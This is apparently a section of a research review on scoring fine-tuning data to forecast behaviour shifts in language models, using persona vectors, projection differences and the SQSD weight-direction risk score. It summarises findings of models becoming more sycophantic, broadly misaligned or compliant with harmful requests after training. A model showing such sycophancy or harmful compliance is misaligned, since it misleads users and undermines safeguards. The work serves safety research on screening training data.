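A score based on a model's activations can respond to what an example would teach a particular model, which a word count can't do. The best-known scores of this kind use persona vectors, introduced by Chen and colleagues (2025). Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe the method in four steps, here for the trait "evil":

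1. Researchers write one prompt that brings out the trait and another that suppresses it, and the model answers the same questions under both.
2. A second model scores every answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. The researchers keep only the answers that clearly follow their prompt and make sense.
3. At one layer, they average the model's activations over all the tokens in the remaining answers, separately for each prompt.
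4. They subtract one average from the other.

The result is the persona vector for that layer:

$$v = \bar h^{+} - \bar h^{-}$$

where *h̄*⁺ is the average with the trait and *h̄*⁻ the average without it. To check the vector, researchers add a multiple of it to the activations while the model writes. If the answers become more evil, the direction influences the trait and isn't just a by-product of it.

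To forecast the effect of a dataset, researchers can measure how far its answers lie along the vector. But a model may already have some of the trait, so the useful quantity is the difference between the dataset's answer *y*<sub>i</sub> to each prompt *x*<sub>i</sub> and the model's own answer *ŷ*<sub>i</sub>. This projection difference can be written as

$$\Delta P = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(h(x_i,y_i)-h(x_i,\hat y_i)\big)\cdot\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

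where *h* is the average activation over an answer's tokens and *N* is the number of examples. A positive value means that the dataset's answers show more of the trait than the model's own, so training should increase it.

The subtraction fits the earlier finding that a model's own answers usually do less damage than answers from elsewhere, since the expected difference is zero for every trait when a model trains on its own answers. But this also means the projection difference cannot predict the changes that such training does cause. In Shimabucoro and colleagues' experiment, Mixtral became more toxic after training on its own answers and Llama-2-7B became less toxic. The projection difference would have predicted no change for either model.

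### Tests of persona vectors as predictors

*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) reports that Chen and colleagues found strong correlations between how training data project onto persona vectors and how the model's behaviour later changes. It mentions sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate, but not toxicity or social bias.

*Concept Influence* (2026), from another group, used the projection difference to filter examples out of datasets known to cause emergent misalignment, then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and measured sycophancy. On every dataset, this reduced sycophancy more than filtering with influence functions, which estimate how a model's output would change if one training example counted for slightly more. The projection difference was the best method tested on two datasets, one of opinions and one of medical advice. The paper suggests this is because the original model was already sycophantic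 about 5% of the time, so subtracting this baseline helps to find the examples that would make it more sycophantic.

In Llama-3.1-8B, simpler vector-based filters also beat influence functions for both evil and sycophancy. Insecure code, one of the datasets meant to cause misalignment, caused none in Llama, so a score that rated the code as dangerous based on its content would have been wrong for this model.

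*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) compared two sets of training texts for each of seven false claims, with less encouraging results. A model had written one set under instructions to assert the claim and never qualify it. The researchers measured both sets on eight persona directions in Qwen3.6-27B, each of which had perfectly separated held-out examples with and without its trait. Only sycophancy was significantly higher in the instructed set for all seven claims. Dishonesty was higher for four and manipulativeness for three, while evil and callousness tended to be lower.

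Even the sycophancy result is hard to interpret. An instruction never to qualify a claim produces compliant writing, so the vector may have detected the style of the texts rather than the misalignment they cause. According to the paper, its data can't separate the two. The same problem would arise with harmless fine-tuning data, such as blunt customer-service replies that might score high on rudeness without making the model abusive.

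*From Data to Behavior* (2026) forecasts how often a model will show a hidden behaviour after fine-tuning. On one task, it predicted a rate of 23.2% for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, but the rate after fine-tuning was 63.4%. The method correctly predicted an increase but missed most of it. Searching the data for keywords or related meanings predicted 0%. The method took about a tenth to a quarter of the computing time of fine-tuning, so it could help decide which datasets need a full test. The two tasks, Panda and NYC, don't measure toxicity or bias.

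### Traits that survive alignment

A vector from the base model can help check data meant for the aligned model only if alignment does not remove the trait's direction. Moskvoretskii and colleagues examined this in OLMo-3-7B, whose developer published checkpoints from throughout pre-training. They extracted vectors for the traits evil, sycophantic, humorous and impolite. They define impolite as having a rude or hostile tone, which makes it the trait closest to toxicity in any of these studies.

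The vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pre-training. They may have appeared earlier, but the method only works on a model that can already write coherent answers. They continued to change for a long time, and the earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with their final versions. Even so, the earliest vectors could steer the finished chat model towards the same trait.

Supervised fine-tuning weakened only the effect of the impolite vector, and DPO later weakened the effects of the evil and sycophantic vectors. Moskvoretskii and colleagues attribute the first result to the polite tone of the training answers. If polite examples suppress rudeness, later training on curt or hostile ones might bring it back. This is conjecture, because the study steered existing models and did not fine-tune any on new data.

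The results agree with earlier evidence that alignment reduces toxicity without removing the ability to produce it. They don't show that harmless fine-tuning increases toxicity again. Apertus-8B, a second model family, was an exception, as evil vectors from before the last part of pre-training had almost no effect on the aligned model. A developer who wanted to use such a vector would have to check that it still works in the model to be trained.

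### A risk score from the model's weights

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* uses directions in a model's weights instead of its activations. The researchers fine-tuned an aligned model on 3,000 unsafe examples and took the change in its weights as a danger direction. To get a safety direction, they trained the same model with DPO on about 10,000 preference examples. They then tracked the weights during ordinary fine-tuning on Dolly and Alpaca.

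In all three models tested, the weights moved steadily in the danger direction and hardly moved along the safety direction. Qwen3-8B was fairly robust at first, with its safety score falling only from about 5 to 4 as its weights moved 6 units in the danger direction. Further training on Dolly then brought the score below 1, even though the weights were moving more slowly. A short trial run could therefore make a dataset look much safer than it is.

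The risk score, called SQSD, measures how far one training example *z* pushes the weights in each direction. For each weight matrix *m* to which LoRA applies,

$$\mathrm{SQSD}_m(z)=\left\langle \frac{\Delta W_m(z)}{\lVert\Delta W_m(z)\rVert},\hat V_{\text{danger},m}\right\rangle-\left\langle \frac{\Delta W_m(z)}{\lVert\Delta W_m(z)\rVert},\hat V_{\text{safety},m}\right\rangle$$

where Δ*W*<sub>m</sub>(*z*) is the change from a single training step on the example, and each *V̂* is a direction scaled to length 1. The total score is the sum over all the matrices. An example scores high, roughly speaking, if the unsafe version of the model finds its answer more probable than the safe version does.

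Dividing by the size of the update prevents short answers from dominating. The first token of an answer is hard to predict, and so is the end token when it comes unexpectedly early. In a short answer, these two tokens make up much of the average loss, so the update is large regardless of content. Without the division, the gap in harmful compliance between the highest- and lowest-scoring groups fell from 69 points to 13 in Qwen3-8B trained on Dolly.

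To test the score, the researchers divided examples into five groups of 1,000, from the highest scores to the lowest, and trained a separate model on each for ten epochs. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that received an unsafe answer, using a danger direction based on BeaverTails:

| Model | Data | Highest scores | Second | Third | Fourth | Lowest scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
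| Qwen3-8B | Dolly | 71.3 | 29.5 | 10.2 | 7.3 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | Alpaca | 50.9 | 19.1 | 18.7 | 7.3 | 3.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Dolly | 79.8 | 57.3 | 37.5 | 5.3 | 4.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Alpaca | 65.8 | 27.3 | 25.5 | 9.6 | 0.4 |
| Llama-2-7B | Dolly | 45.3 | 14.7 | 5.5 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| Llama-2-7B | Alpaca | 30.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

These differences are much larger than random seeds alone would likely produce. Across 12 tests, including those with a second danger direction, the groups came out in the predicted order 10 times. This is good evidence that harmless datasets contain examples with very different effects on refusals.

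Ranking examples with an existing reward model, which scores how safe a question and its answer look, is much simpler than SQSD and was almost as good at finding the highest- and lowest-risk examples. The average gap between the highest- and lowest-risk groups was 43.8 points, compared with 49.9 for SQSD, but the reward model's middle groups were usually out of order. Much of the risk in "harmless" data may therefore come from examples that a safety classifier would already rate as slightly suspicious.

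SQSD also needs a trial fine-tuning run, in addition to the data and the original model. It calculates the danger part from a version of the model saved late in that run, at step 5,850 of about 6,250 for Qwen3-8B. A developer who has completed such a run could test the resulting model directly, so the score is more useful for deciding which examples to remove than for forecasting whether a dataset as a whole will cause problems.

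The choice of saved version also makes the results look better. The researchers normally used the version most sensitive to movement in the danger direction, but chose a lower-ranked one when the first didn't predict the damage consistently. According to their table, they did this in at least 3 of the 12 tests, and all three then gave the right order. A developer with a new dataset couldn't make that correction without first training on every group.

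### Other models and other tests

SQSD scores from Qwen3-8B put groups of Dolly examples in broadly the right order of risk for the 14- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 models and for Llama-3.1-8B. But they were much worse than Llama's own scores at finding safe data for Llama. The group with the lowest Qwen scores led to 28.0% unsafe answers, compared with 4.7% for the group with the lowest Llama scores. Scores based on LoRA also predicted the order after full fine-tuning, although the differences there were small (10.7% unsafe answers for the highest-scoring group and 2.6% for the lowest).

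The order was less reliable across safety tests. For Qwen3-8B trained on Alpaca, the five models ranked in the predicted order on the main test. On AdvBench, the same models gave unsafe answers to 70.0%, 17.7%, 76.0%, 8.7% and 2.9% of requests, with the highest rate in the middle group. Since two tests of harmful compliance can disagree this much, a good ranking on one of them is weak evidence about toxicity.

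Older scores performed poorly when the SQSD researchers tested them on new models and settings. Ranking examples by how close their gradients were to those of harmful examples gave an average gap of only 7 points. LARF, which compares activations at a single layer with safe and unsafe references, separated the extreme groups by 83 points for Qwen3-8B on Dolly but not at all for Llama-2-7B. A competing group ran these comparisons with different training settings from the original papers, so the older methods may deserve another test. No outside group has tested SQSD yet.

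Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, found a similar dependence on the model. They estimated how much each example of harmful advice contributed to emergent misalignment, removed examples based on these estimates and retrained the model. The estimates worked best for the model that had produced them. A general harmfulness score, which doesn't use the model's internals, could also identify the important examples. Both results concern data that are already harmful.

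### Forecasting toxicity itself

Some work applies internal scores to toxicity, but with toxic training data. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) uses influence functions to find the training examples that make toxic completions more likely, then penalises them during training. It describes this as stronger than filtering out toxic examples, which has generally worked less well than other interventions. Vetter and colleagues mention a 2026 filter by Minegishi and colleagues that removes fine-tuning examples close to toxic features in a model's activations. Neither description covers the case that matters most here, where toxicity rises even though the fine-tuning data contains nothing toxic.

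Dolly would be a good dataset to test first, because Llama-3.1-8B Instruct appears in both the Oxford toxicity experiment and the SQSD study. Researchers could train the model on Dolly's highest- and lowest-scoring groups and measure toxicity with the Oxford prompts. If toxicity rose equally after both, SQSD would predict only compliance. They could also calculate Dolly's projection difference on an impolite vector before training. If the value were near zero or negative and toxicity still rose as usual, projection difference would be missing toxicity that returns as a side effect.

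Social bias would need its own scores, because toxicity often rises when bias falls, and vice versa. Persona vectors have an advantage because researchers can build a separate one for each trait. But a vector for "prejudiced" might flag any mention of a group, as toxicity classifiers sometimes do, and a vector for prejudice against women might not predict prejudice against disabled people.

A forecast for whole datasets also requires many more than six of them. For a true correlation ρ, an 80% chance of a significant result needs approximately

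$$n \approx 3+\left(\frac{1.96+0.84}{\operatorname{artanh}\rho}\right)^2$$

datasets. That is about 14 for a correlation of 0.7, or about 22 after a correction for trying 13 features. All of them should be harmless, and each would need several training runs. The researchers should then fix the formula and test it on new datasets and at least one new model family, because a score chosen for its fit to the first group will almost always look better there than anywhere else.
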